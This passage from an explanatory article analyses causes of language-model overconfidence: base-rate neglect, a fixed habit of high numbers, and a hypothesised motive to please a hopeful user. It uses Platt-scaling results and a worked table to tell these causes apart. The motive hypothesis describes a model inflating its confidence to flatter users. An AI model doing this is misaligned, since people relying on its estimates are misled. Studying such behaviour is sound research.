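The arithmetic prompt's success is more informative about neglect. The models had the necessary numbers and could combine them, but didn't do so accurately when answering directly. Nobody gained from a high answer, so a motive is unlikely. The direct answers may also contain ordinary calculation errors, and only varying the base rate would distinguish these from neglect. Jhang mentions limited attention and "motivated self-rationalization" as possible explanations for other patterns in the study, but treats both as untested.

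### Rescaling estimates afterwards

Rescaling a model's confidence estimates doesn't change the model or its prompt, so its success is little evidence about the cause of overconfidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, applied Platt scaling to the token probabilities of four open code models. On one set of tasks, CodeLlama succeeded only 6.5% of the time, and rescaling reduced its Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061. Giving every program a 6.5% chance of success would also score 0.061, so rescaling corrected the overall level of the estimates but added almost no information about which programs worked.

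Rescaling becomes more informative if the researcher fits the correction in one setting and tests it in another. Suppose the evidence always has an LR of 2, and the researcher fits a constant shift in log-odds on prompts with a base rate of 10% and a user who hopes for success. In each pure case, the corrected estimate is then 18%, which is right. Applying the same correction at a base rate of 60%, where the right answer is 75%, would give:

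| Cause of the original overconfidence | Hopeful user | Neutral user |
|---|---|---|
| Complete neglect of the base rate | 18% | 18% |
| Fixed habit of writing high numbers | 75% | 75% |
| Motive to please a hopeful user | 75% | 56% |

The correction for neglect fails when the base rate changes, because the model's estimate doesn't change with it, and the correction for a motive to please fails when the user no longer hopes for success. A correction that works in both cases suggests that the overconfidence is a fixed habit, whatever its origin.
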